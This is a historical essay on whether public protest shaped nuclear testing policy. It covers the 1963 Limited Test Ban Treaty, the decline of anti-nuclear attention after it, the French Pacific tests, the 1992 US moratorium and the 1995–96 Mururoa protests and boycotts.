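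Graham thinks the campaigners could have won more. They had concentrated on fallout and an immediate halt, while most Americans wanted an agreement that bound Moscow and provided for verification. Norman Cousins, co-chairman of the campaign group SANE, began organising some 30 groups behind a treaty only in October 1962, and it was the following spring before their advertising stressed that the treaty would bind both sides. In July 1963, Kennedy's pollster, Louis Harris, finally asked the question that revealed strong support for a mutual ban. According to an aide, Kennedy first noticed that support from crowds' responses to his speeches.

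Some of Kennedy's advisers later said he regretted not negotiating a comprehensive ban. Still, better polling would not have persuaded Khrushchev to admit more inspectors. A private count of senators in the spring of 1963 also put a comprehensive ban ten votes short. Strong poll results might have won some of those votes, but Graham concedes it is unclear whether Kennedy would have tried to override the opposition or could have succeeded.

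### From Cuba to Moscow

The missile crisis of October 1962 explains the timing of the treaty better than public opinion does. It gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to reduce the risk of war and a chance to show that they could agree on something. Graham found little evidence that the crisis changed Americans' views on testing. They had supported a mutual ban since at least 1955, and such steady support alone cannot explain why governments agreed in 1963 and not before.

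Norman Cousins helped Kennedy and Khrushchev reach the 1963 treaty. According to Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, Pope John XXIII had asked Cousins to speak to Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican, and Cousins offered to carry a message from Kennedy as well. Kennedy asked him to say that Washington wanted peaceful relations and saw a test ban as a way towards them. Cousins and Khrushchev talked alone for more than three hours in December 1962, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter about a test ban.

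The talks then stalled over the number of inspections. Khrushchev believed Washington would accept between two and four a year, and he had persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three. Khrushchev felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963 to insist that the United States was sincere. After six hours Khrushchev accepted there had been "an honest misunderstanding", but said the next move was up to Kennedy.

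Cousins urged Kennedy to make a dramatic speech about peace and wrote a draft, which the president's speechwriter used. Kennedy spoke at American University in Washington on 10 June. He announced high-level talks in Moscow and a halt to American atmospheric tests. Negotiators in Moscow initialled the limited treaty on 25 July.

Cousins's role is good evidence that a campaigner influenced the diplomacy, but he did so by carrying messages and suggesting a speech. Kennedy used him because Khrushchev would listen to him, not because SANE was threatening to turn voters against the president. Cousins might never have gained such access without the movement he helped to lead, though his magazine and a request from the pope may also have contributed.

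Governments had other reasons to sign. Kennedy hoped that a test ban would make it harder for China to build a bomb, and his envoy raised the subject in Moscow. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that the treaty was part of a wider settlement over Germany that gave Moscow some assurance that West Germany would not acquire nuclear weapons. These aims help explain why Khrushchev signed a limited ban in 1963 much like the one he had rejected in 1961. Western protests against fallout can hardly account for that change. But these aims explain less well why the treaty had a rule against spreading debris across borders, since a ban on all tests would have obstructed new nuclear powers more effectively.

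Two of Kennedy's advisers gave the public most of the credit for the 1963 treaty. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, singled out SANE and Women Strike for Peace, while McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said that world opinion was the main cause. Their testimony deserves weight because both took part in the decisions. But they credited different publics, and neither statement explains why the same pressure had failed to produce a treaty two years earlier.

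### Getting the treaty through the Senate

Kennedy presented the treaty to Americans on television on 26 July. He said that it would end "the atmospheric tests which have so alarmed mankind", and that it could reduce tension with Moscow, free the world from the dangers of fallout, help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and slow the arms race in a way that strengthened American security. He conceded that the number of children harmed by fallout might seem statistically small, but refused to treat their deaths as a matter of statistics. His case for the treaty thus included the campaigners' argument that fallout exposed people to risks they had not chosen.

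The Senate could still have rejected the treaty. With 99 senators voting, it needed 66 votes, so 34 opponents could block it. Graham counts 23 senators who consistently voted against the administration on related matters, which left opponents only 11 votes short. Cousins helped run a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, planned the public campaign with the White House and debated Teller on television.

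In August, Gallup asked people who had heard of the treaty whether the Senate should approve it. Sixty-three per cent said yes, 17 per cent said no and the rest had no opinion. Graham thinks published polls like this persuaded wavering senators that they had nothing to gain from a fight. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Those polls are better evidence that the public permitted the treaty than that it demanded one. When the Minnesota Poll asked in August what would win or lose Kennedy votes in 1964, 10 per cent named the treaty as something that would win him votes and only 1 per cent as something that would lose them. A senator risked little public disapproval by supporting the treaty and had little public support to gain by opposing it.

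The military was harder to satisfy. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised to increase underground testing and to keep the country ready to resume atmospheric tests.

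## Underground testing and the loss of public attention after 1963

The 1963 treaty stopped the tests that spread fallout but left the United States free to carry out as many as it liked underground. This removed most of the reason for voters and protesters to punish governments if they objected mainly to fallout, but not if they objected to testing itself.

The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes how Americans' concern about nuclear weapons faded. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 per cent did, and the subject soon dropped off the list of urgent problems. Magazine coverage of nuclear weapons, which had risen sharply from 1954, fell after 1963. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates in the early 1960s, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the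 group disbanded.

The two percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because they may come from different questions. Boyer's footnote cites a Gallup volume and a book that followed up Hadley Cantril's surveys of people's hopes and fears. According to the World Database of Happiness, Cantril asked people an open question about their fears and worries for their country's future. People are more likely to mention war in response to that question than to Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country today.

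Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, tracks answers to the Gallup question alone. International problems made up 72 per cent of the answers in November 1962, just after the missile crisis, and 20 per cent in June 1964. They passed 50 per cent again in February 1965, as the war in Vietnam escalated. The figures confirm a steep fall from 1962 to 1964, but they cover all foreign problems and cannot isolate nuclear weapons. The series also has a gap between December 1962 and March 1964, so it does not show whether the fall began before or after the treaty.

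Pollsters also largely stopped asking Americans whether they expected a world war. Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, counted some 200 times they had asked since 1944, only a few of them after 1963.

### Did the United States test more after the treaty?

Boyer also wrote that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison seems unfair because the earlier period includes almost three years of moratorium. The yearly figures in *U.S. Nuclear Tests (1945-1992)* can be used to check his claim.

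| Period | US tests | Testing conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–1958 | 151 | Mostly atmospheric; halt from November 1958 |
| 1959–1963 | 153 | No tests until September 1961 |
| 1964–1968 | 229 | All underground |

The claim holds even if the comparison is with the five years before the moratorium. However, the United States conducted all 153 tests of the middle period in about 27 months, or roughly 67 a year. After the treaty the rate was 46 a year, so testing had slowed from its peak.

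*United States' Nuclear Tests*, which lists the tests by series, shows the reason for the slowdown. The main Nevada series of 1961–62 had 44 explosions, nearly all of them underground, and the main series of the next eight years had between 38 and 52 each. The treaty made no visible difference to these series, but it ended testing like the Pacific series of 1962, whose 31 explosions released 34.6 megatons. The 319 explosions in the main series between 1963 and 1970 released 16.2 megatons, less than half as much.

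In 1993 the Energy Department disclosed 204 of these tests that the government had never announced. The government had announced most of the others, but few people outside Nevada took notice. By 1975 Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was calling the treaty both an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

### Boyer's explanations and their dates

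Boyer thought two popular explanations could not account for the decline in public attention after 1963. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had argued that people protect themselves from the thought of annihilation by going numb, and others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both forces were already at work in May 1960, when thousands of people went to a SANE rally at Madison Square Garden.

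Boyer put more weight on a feeling that the danger had passed. This fits the timing in Smith's figures, which show that the share of Americans who expected a world war within five years fell from 53 per cent in September 1961 to 24 per cent in April 1963, a few months before the treaty. But the share had been just as low in 1959, when the campaign against testing was growing, so reduced fear of war was not enough to end the campaign. In 1963 there was also a signed agreement, which people could take as proof that governments were dealing with the problem. The later arms control treaties that Boyer mentions, such as the SALT agreements of 1972, may have prolonged this confidence but came too late to have started it.

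Boyer also thought that nuclear weapons lost their immediacy once mushroom clouds disappeared from the news. This fits the dates well too, although two of the best-known films about nuclear war, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*, came out in 1964. In early 1964 St. Louis milk still contained about as much strontium-90 as in 1959, when the readings made news. If the readings alone had driven public concern, it should have stayed high for at least another year. People seem to have paid attention to them because governments were still testing, or might resume, and parents could hope to stop the tests. By 1964 protest could not remove the fallout that was already in the air and had yet to come down.

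Two of his other explanations rely on developments that came too late to have started the decline in public attention. Enthusiasm for peaceful nuclear power may have softened the atom's image, but the power programme gained momentum only in the mid-1960s. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, gave his best-known public account of deterrence in 1967, arguing that each side's ability to destroy the other would keep both from attacking. This may have reassured people, but they had already stopped worrying by then.

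The war in Vietnam accounts for much of the later silence about nuclear testing, but not all of it. When Gallup asked people in 1969 to name the two or three most important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent the danger of nuclear war. When SANE's board met in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and proliferation shared ninth place on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. But the main American escalation began in February 1965, after the Student Peace Union had dissolved, and interest did not revive when the war ended in 1975. The following spring Norman Cousins, who had carried Kennedy's messages to Khrushchev, wrote that "the anti-testing clamor of the Sixties now seems far off and almost unreal".

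Student activists had their own reasons for leaving the disarmament movement, some of which predated the treaty. In 1960, after a senator accused SANE of harbouring communists, the organisation barred communists from membership, and its student branch broke away. Many of the students who marched for disarmament in the next two years went on to join Students for a Democratic Society, a radical group that preferred organising the poor to lobbying officials. In its 1963 manifesto, the group assumed that the Kennedy administration was rational enough to avoid a nuclear war. This history helps explain why a few thousand young activists moved on, but it does little to explain why magazine editors lost interest at the same time.

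The treaty and the easing of tension around it thus best explain why public attention began to decline, and Vietnam explains much of why the decline lasted as long as it did. Boyer later softened his account of the decline's extent, writing in an introduction to his essay collection *Fallout* (1998) that engagement with the nuclear threat "somewhat diminished" after 1963 but by no means disappeared.

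### When underground tests leaked

Underground tests sometimes vented, meaning that radioactive gas and dust escaped through cracks in the ground. The worst American case was Baneberry, a 10-kiloton explosion in Nevada on 18 December 1970. A fissure opened near the shaft, and a radioactive cloud rose about three kilometres into the air. It contaminated dozens of workers at the site, two of whom died of leukaemia in 1974. Their widows sued, and the judge found the government negligent but did not find that the radiation had caused the leukaemia.

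The Atomic Energy Commission stopped testing for about six months while it revised its methods of sealing the shafts. The series under way had 16 explosions, compared with 52 in the previous one, but the next had 34. The commission's own engineers were responsible for this large interruption. No national campaign followed, even though Baneberry was sudden, visible and easy to trace to the government. It shared much of what had made Castle Bravo a focusing event, but it did not threaten a food that millions of people ate, and hardly anyone was still organised to exploit it.

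Radioactive leaks that crossed borders provoked little more reaction. In January 1965, a shallow Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan released debris that reached Japan, apparently breaching the treaty. The US government asked for an explanation, the Soviet government replied that the amount was insignificant, and the matter ended there.

Some Americans and Canadians did protest against an underground test in 1971, when the commission prepared to explode a bomb of almost five megatons beneath Amchitka, an island off Alaska. Opponents feared that it would leak radiation and set off an earthquake and a tidal wave. Campaigners in Vancouver chartered a fishing boat to sail towards the site, and their group became Greenpeace. The Supreme Court voted four to three against stopping the test, and the commission carried it out on 6 November. No tidal wave followed, and the commission never tested on the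 island again. Evidently the public could still object to an underground test if it seemed to put them in physical danger.

### French tests in the open air

France had not signed the treaty or promised to limit its testing. It began testing in French Polynesia in July 1966 and carried out 41 atmospheric tests there by 1974, which gave the public a second chance to act against fallout.

The people most exposed were badly placed to protest. *Radiological Risk Imposition as Environmental Violence* (2024) describes how the inhabitants of Mangareva, an island downwind, gave a banquet for officials observing the first test. When the military found fallout coming down on the island, it flew the officials out and told the islanders nothing. A French doctor who visited soon afterwards reported that the local priest did not know what fallout was. Some Polynesian politicians objected strongly, but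 many islanders came to depend on jobs and aid tied to the test centre, and protest within the territory remained limited until 1995.

Opposition was stronger in Australia and New Zealand, which also received fallout. At first their governments sent only what one historian called "timid and respectful diplomatic notes", according to *Pacific Fall-Out*, an essay on the Australian reaction. In 1972 and 1973 trade unions in both countries banned French ships, aircraft and mail, and some shoppers boycotted French goods. The Canadian David McTaggart sailed his yacht into the test zone in 1972, and a French naval vessel rammed it. When he returned the next year, French sailors boarded the yacht and beat him. France denied the beating until the press published photographs taken by one of his crew.

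Labour governments took office in Australia and New Zealand at the end of 1972 and adopted the campaign against French tests. New Zealand sent a frigate to the test area with a cabinet minister on board, and in May 1973 both countries took France to the International Court of Justice. Australia argued that France had no right to put radioactive particles on Australian territory in any quantity, and that fear of them was itself an injury. In June the court issued an interim order that France should avoid tests "causing the deposit of radio-active fallout on Australian territory". France rejected the court's authority and exploded at least four more bombs in July and August.

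In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move its tests underground once that summer's series was over. In December the International Court of Justice ruled that it no longer had anything to decide. The passage *Pacific Fall-Out* quotes from Australia's application asks only for a ruling against "further atmospheric nuclear weapon tests". On that point Australia got what it had asked for, even though France had defied the court's interim order. *Pacific Fall-Out* treats the outcome as a disappointment for countries that had wanted to end testing completely.

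It is harder to say whether pressure forced the change. The union action, protest boats and lawsuits all came before the announcement, and *Radiological Risk Imposition as Environmental Violence* finds that foreign censure had begun to weigh on French members of parliament. Drilling deep shafts into a coral atoll also cost more than hanging a bomb from a balloon. But France had already tested underground in Algeria, and by 1974 it had spent six years developing the hydrogen bomb it first exploded in 1968. Its announcement attributed the move to progress in the weapons programme. Public pressure probably hastened the change, but by then the government had a good, permitted substitute in underground testing.

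France exploded another 152 bombs, all underground. Tension with its neighbours eased at once, though some opposition remained. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour as it prepared to sail to Mururoa, killing a photographer. The sinking drew great attention to the tests, but France continued them at the same rate, with eight a year from 1984 to 1988, according to the Arms Control Association.

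### Was the public simply satisfied?

People may have stopped protesting after 1963 because they had got what they wanted. This explanation has considerable merit. Wittner (2013), in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, attributes the decline partly to exhaustion and the Vietnam War, but also to a belief among activists and the public that the treaty and better relations with Moscow had ended the crisis. Australians and New Zealanders, who were still receiving fresh fallout, continued to protest, and their protests subsided when the fallout stopped.

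In the autumn of 1976, rain brought fallout from a Chinese atmospheric test down on Pennsylvania, and radioactive iodine appeared in milk there. Americans mostly did not complain, and nobody revived the campaigns of 1962. If the public had gone quiet because the test ban satisfied it, the return of fallout should have renewed the complaints. The three signatories kept to the ban on atmospheric tests, but they had little reason to break it because they could test underground, so their compliance is weak evidence that they still feared their voters.

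Americans were also dissatisfied with underground testing when asked about it. In the early 1980s, activists proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Polls found that 70 to 80 per cent of Americans supported a freeze, much as majorities in the 1950s had favoured a mutual test ban. For nearly twenty years, a large part of the public had apparently been willing to end all tests but had not cared enough to demand it. The 1963 treaty met the protesters' most urgent demand by banning atmospheric tests, which left no movement to press for an end to underground ones.

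### The American moratorium of 1992

The freeze campaign brought nuclear weapons back into politics. Wittner attributes the revival to accidents at nuclear power plants, the end of the Vietnam War and the return of the Cold War, followed by alarm at the Reagan administration's talk of nuclear war. In June 1982 nearly a million people attended a rally in New York. That autumn voters backed a freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. A halt to testing was only one part of the proposal, and the campaign did not achieve it. The United States carried out 18 tests in 1984.

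The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted his country's nuclear tests in August 1985. According to Wittner, he did so on the advice of Bernard Lown, an American physician who had co-founded an international doctors' movement against nuclear war. Reagan did not stop American tests, and in 1986 the United States tested 14 times while the Soviet Union did not test. That August, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests if Moscow continued its halt, but Democratic leaders dropped the measure in October, before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

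Six years later a similar measure became law. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed. A protest movement in Kazakhstan, which started after a test there leaked in 1989, had helped to close the main Soviet test site, and Russia was observing its own moratorium. American testing had also declined, without any law to limit it, from 18 tests in 1984 to seven in 1991. President Bush still wanted to continue with up to six tests a year.

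Congress refused, and in 1992 Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached a moratorium to a spending bill, with support from arms control groups that had lobbied for a test ban for years. The law stopped all tests until July 1993. After that it allowed no more than 15, mainly to check the safety of existing weapons, and none after September 1996 unless another country tested. Bush objected to these terms but signed the bill on 2 October, a month before an election. The bill also included money for a particle accelerator in Texas, his home state.

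The end of the Cold War probably mattered most. Congress had failed to impose a halt in 1986, when the movement was much larger, and succeeded after the Soviet Union had collapsed, even though the movement was shrinking. The activists may still have mattered, because the weapon laboratories and the president wanted more tests, and without a proposal ready and legislators committed to it, testing might have continued at the lower rate. The lobbyists and their allies in Congress secured the halt with little help from the public, who were no longer paying much attention to nuclear weapons. President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993, and the United States carried out none of the 15 tests that the law had allowed.

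## The protests against French tests at Mururoa in 1995 and 1996

President François Mitterrand suspended French nuclear tests in April 1992, a few months before the United States stopped testing. The decision dismayed his weapons specialists. In January 1993 he promised not to resume testing as long as the United States and Russia also refrained. Both were still refraining on 13 June 1995, when Jacques Chirac, who had been president for less than a month, announced that France would test again. The new tests would be underground, like every French test since 1975, and would spread little or no measurable fallout to other countries. Even so, they provoked far more protest than Mitterrand's underground tests had.

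### Chirac's announcement

Chirac planned eight tests beneath Mururoa and the nearby atoll of Fangataufa between September 1995 and the end of May 1996, after which France would sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and never test again. According to *A Brief Madness* (Nossal and Vivian, 1997), a history of the Australian reaction, the defence ministry wanted to test an early production model of the TN-75, a new warhead for French submarines. Officials gave reporters broader reasons, saying that France's weapons were becoming obsolete and that its scientists needed data from real explosions before they could replace testing with computer simulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France Seeks to Make Case for Nuclear Tests in Pacific*. They denied that they were designing a miniature bomb.

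In the same announcement, Chirac promised to sign the treaty, so the later protests cannot have produced that promise, although he may have made it because he expected opposition. He evidently expected much less opposition than he met. Dejevsky (1995), in *How France lost the battle of Mururoa Atoll*, listed what the French government had overlooked. That summer came ten years after French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior* and fifty years after Hiroshima. Anticolonial feeling had grown in the Pacific, and the government had little idea how well environmental groups could organise a boycott. German consumers had just boycotted Shell over its plan to sink the Brent Spar oil platform, but the affair had drawn little notice in France.

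### The boarding, the first test and the riots

Greenpeace sent *Rainbow Warrior II* into the exclusion zone around Mururoa in July, timing its arrival for the anniversary of the first ship's sinking. The ship carried journalists, including an Australian television crew with a satellite link. French commandos dressed in black boarded it, smashed the wheelhouse windows with sledgehammers and threw tear gas into the radio room, where a Greenpeace spokeswoman was giving a live interview to a New Zealand station. Broadcasters around the world showed the pictures the next day.

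France soon released the ship, but seized it again in September, along with a second Greenpeace vessel. A Greenpeace organiser told reporters that this had severely hampered the campaign, because the pictures from the ships had been crucial. The French government had learned that confiscating ships kept the tests off television more effectively than storming them on camera.

By early September about 3 million people, including 1,200 French scientists, had signed petitions against the tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France Detonates Nuclear Device at Pacific Test Site*. Ten times as many people had signed petitions in Japan alone after Castle Bravo. Police in Paris arrested 300 people who were trying to deliver a petition to Chirac's office. On 5 September France exploded the first bomb, which had a yield of less than 20 kilotons.

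Riots broke out the next day in Papeete, the capital of French Polynesia. Rioters wrecked much of the international airport and looted the town centre. The plan to test had already strengthened demands for independence in the territory, and after the riots some people abroad began to oppose French rule as well as the tests. Foreign governments did not want to dispute French rule. Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, insisted that his country objected to the tests and not to France's presence in Tahiti, and the opposition backed him.

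France conducted the second test on 1 October and four more by 27 January 1996. The last, beneath Fangataufa, was the largest, at about 120 kilotons. Chirac, who was about to visit the United States, declared on television on 29 January a "definitive end" to French testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France Ends Nuclear Tests, to Press for Ban*. That was two days after the explosion, not one, as the CTBTO's anniversary article says.

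### How people and governments reacted

In a June poll, 95 per cent of Australians opposed the tests. In France, summer polls found that about 60 per cent opposed them, although a clear majority still wanted France to keep its nuclear weapons. Like Americans polled in the 1950s, many French people viewed the weapons and the testing separately. Jacques Bouchard, who directed military applications at the French atomic energy agency, accepted this reading of the polls, saying that most people disliked tests "if you can avoid it".

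Some Australians took action against the tests. An estimated 25,000 people demonstrated in Sydney on Bastille Day, and the French embassy received 13,000 letters of protest in two months. Unions cut off telephone repairs and mail to French diplomatic missions, which put Australia in breach of its treaty obligations. A young man burned down much of the premises of France's honorary consul in Perth and went to prison for three years. Much of the anger was directed at people with no connection to the French state. Restaurants with French names lost customers, and tradesmen who did French polishing, a way of finishing furniture, received abusive telephone calls.

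The Australian government had not planned to do much. When a journalist asked Evans whether the French decision was less bad than it might have been, he answered "Exactly" and explained that a short final series leading to a treaty differed from open-ended testing. The press reported his answer without the explanation. Voters thought the government was too soft, and within ten days of the French announcement the Cabinet toughened its response. It recalled the ambassador from Paris for consultations, banned visits by French warships and refused new contracts to sell uranium to France until France signed the test ban treaty. In August the defence minister barred the French company Dassault from bidding for a A$740 million contract to supply training aircraft.

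These measures are good evidence that voters can push their government to punish another one, though the Australian government was careful to limit its own costs. Existing uranium contracts continued, although 75 per cent of Australians told pollsters in September that they wanted the exports stopped. The Cabinet refused to restrict other trade, even though France accounted for only about 2 per cent of Australia's total. Dassault's aircraft had never been a favourite to win. France responded by recalling its own ambassador and withdrawing its state electricity company from the bidding for a privatisation in Victoria.

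In August 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen the case it had brought against French tests in 1973. The court refused in September because it held that the 1973 case concerned only atmospheric tests. France's move to underground testing had therefore protected it legally as well as politically. The South Pacific Forum, an organisation of the region's governments, suspended its formal dialogue with France after the second test.

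In December the United Nations General Assembly deplored current nuclear testing and urged an immediate end to it. The resolution was not binding and did not name France. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* reported that ten of the European Union's 15 members voted at the United Nations for a halt, which was more painful for Paris than the resolution itself. Chirac's government was then offering to extend the protection of French nuclear weapons to its European partners, but few were interested.

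### What the boycott cost France

Ettenson and Klein (2005), in *The fallout from French nuclear testing in the South Pacific*, studied the boycott of French goods by surveying Australian consumers during the tests and again a year after the dispute ended. They measured anger at France separately from opinions of French goods. During the tests, angrier consumers were less willing to buy French products, regardless of how they rated their quality. A year later, consumers still felt strongly hostile to France, and there were signs that this hostility was beginning to lower their opinion of the goods.

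Heslop, Lu and Cray (2007), in *Reaching New Heights after Falling to the Depths*, object that Ettenson and Klein asked about the tests before they asked about the products, which could have coloured the later answers. Their own questionnaire did not mention testing. They gave it to about 300 people in a city on Australia's west coast in each of three years, and by chance the first survey came before the crisis. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

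| Statement rated | 1992 | 1995 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France is trustworthy | 4.37 | 3.44 | 5.01 |
| French products show good workmanship | 5.25 | 5.10 | 5.35 |
| Willing to buy French products | 4.21 | 3.14 | 4.84 |

Australians' willingness to buy French products fell by a quarter in 1995, while their rating of French workmanship hardly changed. This supports Ettenson and Klein's main finding despite the flaw in their questionnaire. By 2005 Australians thought better of France than they had before the tests. The two teams' later results are compatible, since anger could easily last one year and disappear within ten. Heslop, Lu and Cray (2009), in *Australian consumers' attitudes toward France a decade after nuclear testing*, interpret the recovery as forgiveness, but they did not ask respondents about forgiving France, and many may have forgotten the tests.

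The evidence on what people bought is less clear than the evidence on what they told the researchers. Nossal and Vivian cite a survey that found a sharp fall in trade between the two countries in the first half of 1996. Sales in Australia fell by 30 per cent for Renault cars and 20 per cent for champagne, and reportedly by as much as half for luxury goods. In annual figures, however, Heslop and colleagues found no period in which Australia's imports from France declined, although imports stopped growing around 1995 and did not return to their earlier trend until about 2003.

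Heslop and colleagues attribute the whole gap between the trend and actual imports to the boycott. That is too much to infer from a line drawn through five years of growth, since exchange rates or a change in large orders could also have slowed imports. An eight-year boycott is also hard to reconcile with the fact that, by most accounts, consumers stopped protesting within months.

Business customers were less inclined to join in. *Buyer animosity in business to business markets* (Edwards, Gut and Mavondo, 2006) compared how French firms in Australia fared with industrial buyers and with consumers, and found less hostility among the industrial buyers. A factory that relies on a French supplier for parts has more to lose by switching than a shopper who picks a different wine. Electrical circuitry was among Australia's most valuable imports from France, so a consumer boycott could not affect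 much of the trade.

Wine was the obvious target elsewhere. France had exported $4.4 billion worth in 1994, a fifth of it to Britain. By early September 1995, Bordeaux producers were reporting a drop of about 5 per cent in foreign orders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vintage Protest*, and some feared losing a third of their revenue for the year. Greenpeace passed on reports that French wine sales in Australia had fallen by 30 per cent, but these were still unconfirmed when the Los Angeles Times' *France's Resumption of Nuclear Testing Could Have Investment Impact* appeared in July 1995.

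At the end of the test series, The Moscow Times described the economic effect on France as slight, limited almost entirely to a dip in wine sales in Japan and northern Europe. France remained the most visited country in the world in 1995.

The boycott also put only indirect pressure on Chirac. A British campaigner explained that it was meant to make France's powerful farm lobby complain to him. But the president of the Bordeaux producers' association called it an act of economic war over a decision in which growers had had no say, and French people of all political views resented it, including many who opposed the tests. Shell had been an easier target because it had made the decision that people were protesting against.

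### Why France stopped at six

Campaigners have claimed a larger victory than these figures support. ICAN's *How the Refusal to Buy from France Helped End Nuclear Testing*, in its introduction to an interview with the Australian activist Helen Caldicott, credits a global movement with forcing France to stop. But Chirac had promised in June that this series would be France's last, so the protesters can take credit for at most the two tests he dropped. Nossal and Vivian make this narrower claim, writing that Chirac "essentially caved in to world opinion" when he shortened the series.

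The number began to shrink before the first explosion:

| Date | Planned or completed tests |
|---|---|
| 13 June 1995 | Eight |
| August 1995 | "Seven to eight", in a newspaper report from the test site |
| Eve of the first test, September 1995 | "Six to eight", according to Chirac |
| 29 January 1996 | Six completed, series over |

The August figure may just be loose reporting, since some newspapers still wrote of seven or eight tests after Chirac had mentioned six. Chirac's statement in a television interview on the eve of the first test is more important. He said that France would finish early if its scientists got the information they needed.

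The interview came after nearly twelve weeks of protest, so public pressure could have prompted it. The riots in Papeete, the Forum's suspension of France and the vote in the General Assembly came too late to have prompted it, but they might have affected Chirac's final choice between six and eight tests. By then, Australians had largely stopped protesting. Nossal and Vivian say the outburst lasted three and a half months from the June announcement, and think Chirac's hint helped to end it by taking the pressure off the Australian government. The hint was therefore useful to Chirac whether or not he had already decided to stop at six.

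The pace of the tests suggests that France wanted to finish quickly. The six tests it carried out were about 29 days apart on average, while eight tests spread evenly from 5 September to the end of May would have been about 38 days apart. A government unconcerned about its reputation had little reason to hurry, unless its scientists were ready sooner than planned.

In January, Chirac gave both explanations, saying that six successful tests had given France what it needed and that he was "not insensitive to public opinion". His defence minister, Charles Millon, called all six particularly successful and expected scientists to begin simulating explosions within months. Both men had a reason to present an early finish as a success. However, nobody has produced a record of French weapon designers asking for the last two tests and Chirac refusing them. The evidence is therefore much weaker than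 for Eisenhower's decision in 1958, when he overruled experts who wanted to continue testing.

On this evidence, the protests probably made Chirac keener to finish early, and he could do so with little loss once the scientists had their data. He gave up the two tests the government needed least and carried out the six it valued most, against the wishes of most French voters. Those voters had little means of stopping him because he had just begun a seven-year term and did not have to face another presidential election until 2002.

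### The total ban and the nuclear-free zone

The protests may have influenced two other French decisions. On 10 August 1995 France announced that it would support a test ban covering explosions of any size. It had previously wanted the treaty to permit very small ones, as had the United States and Britain. The timing suggests a response to protest, since the government had begun its campaign to limit the damage in early August, according to Dejevsky. Chirac could offer critics a stricter treaty without giving up any planned tests.

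But the American government was reconsidering the same question, and President Clinton announced the same position the next day. American scientific advisers had concluded that existing weapons could be kept reliable without very small explosions. France was also about to obtain the data for its simulations, so it had less need of small explosions. The protests plausibly explain why France announced the change in mid-August, but it is doubtful that they explain the change itself. If they did contribute to it, that mattered more than the two cancelled tests, because the change removed an exception that would have weakened the treaty for every state.

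France's decision to sign the protocols of the South Pacific nuclear-free zone is easier to connect with its testing. The 1985 treaty that created the zone has protocols for the nuclear powers, including one that bans them from testing there. France could not sign that protocol while it was testing at Mururoa, and the United States and Britain had not signed either. On 20 October 1995, between the second and third French tests, the three governments jointly announced that they would sign the protocols in the first half of 1996. They signed on 25 March, eight weeks after the last test.

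The announcement may have been timed to calm the region. By the time France signed the protocol, however, it no longer needed the test site and had already promised to stop the testing that the protocol banned. Protest can explain why France made a formal commitment to its neighbours so soon, but it explains less about why France stopped testing there, because Chirac had announced in June that the site's work was ending. The signature still had some value, since a later president who wanted to test at Mururoa would have to break or leave a treaty, not just break a promise.

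### Why almost clean tests made people so angry

Some people feared contamination even though little was likely to reach them. One Sydney newspaper ran the headline "Radiation sprayed all over Australia", but Nossal and Vivian consider this highly unlikely given the distance, the winds and the depth of the explosions. French scientists fired the bombs in shafts 600 to 900 metres deep, in the volcanic rock beneath the coral. They said that each explosion melted the surrounding rock, which then hardened into a kind of glass and trapped the radioactivity. Foreign scientists who visited Mururoa in the 1980s agreed that it was only slightly contaminated, but worried that repeated explosions would crack the atoll and eventually let radioactive material leak out.

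Fear of radiation therefore had some basis, but it does not explain why protest grew so much in 1995. Millon complained on television about the outcry over Chirac's series, which was much shorter than the 86 tests he said had taken place under Mitterrand. The same fear could have applied to those earlier tests, which used the same atolls and the same method, so something other than the physical danger must have changed.

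One change was that France had stopped testing in 1992. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union were testing too, and each new French explosion continued an established practice. By 1995 the Cold War was over, and the United States, Russia and Britain had not tested for more than two years, although China had. Nossal and Vivian suggest that many Australians had taken the 1992 moratorium as a chance to put old quarrels with France behind them, and felt betrayed when Chirac ended it. The moratorium had also set a clear standard, which made it easy for people to see when France broke it.

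Chirac also seemed to be breaking a recent promise. In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have given up nuclear weapons, agreed to make it permanent. As part of the same package, the nuclear powers were to exercise "utmost restraint" over testing until a comprehensive ban took effect. Chirac announced his tests about a month later. The wording did not forbid testing, and France could argue that a short final series showed restraint. But states without nuclear weapons could no longer withhold a permanent extension, and many of them saw the French decision as bad faith. Diplomats probably cared more about this than did the Australians who protested by pouring French wine down the sink.

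The location made the tests seem unjust as well. The head of Australia's trade union council told France to test "in Bordeaux, not our back yard". French officials replied that building a new site in France for a final series would take too long and cost too much. Nossal and Vivian dismiss this as a convenient excuse, since French voters would never have tolerated tests near their homes. The government's claim that the tests were safe made its choice of site hard to defend, and people in the Pacific could object to that choice without knowing anything about radiation.

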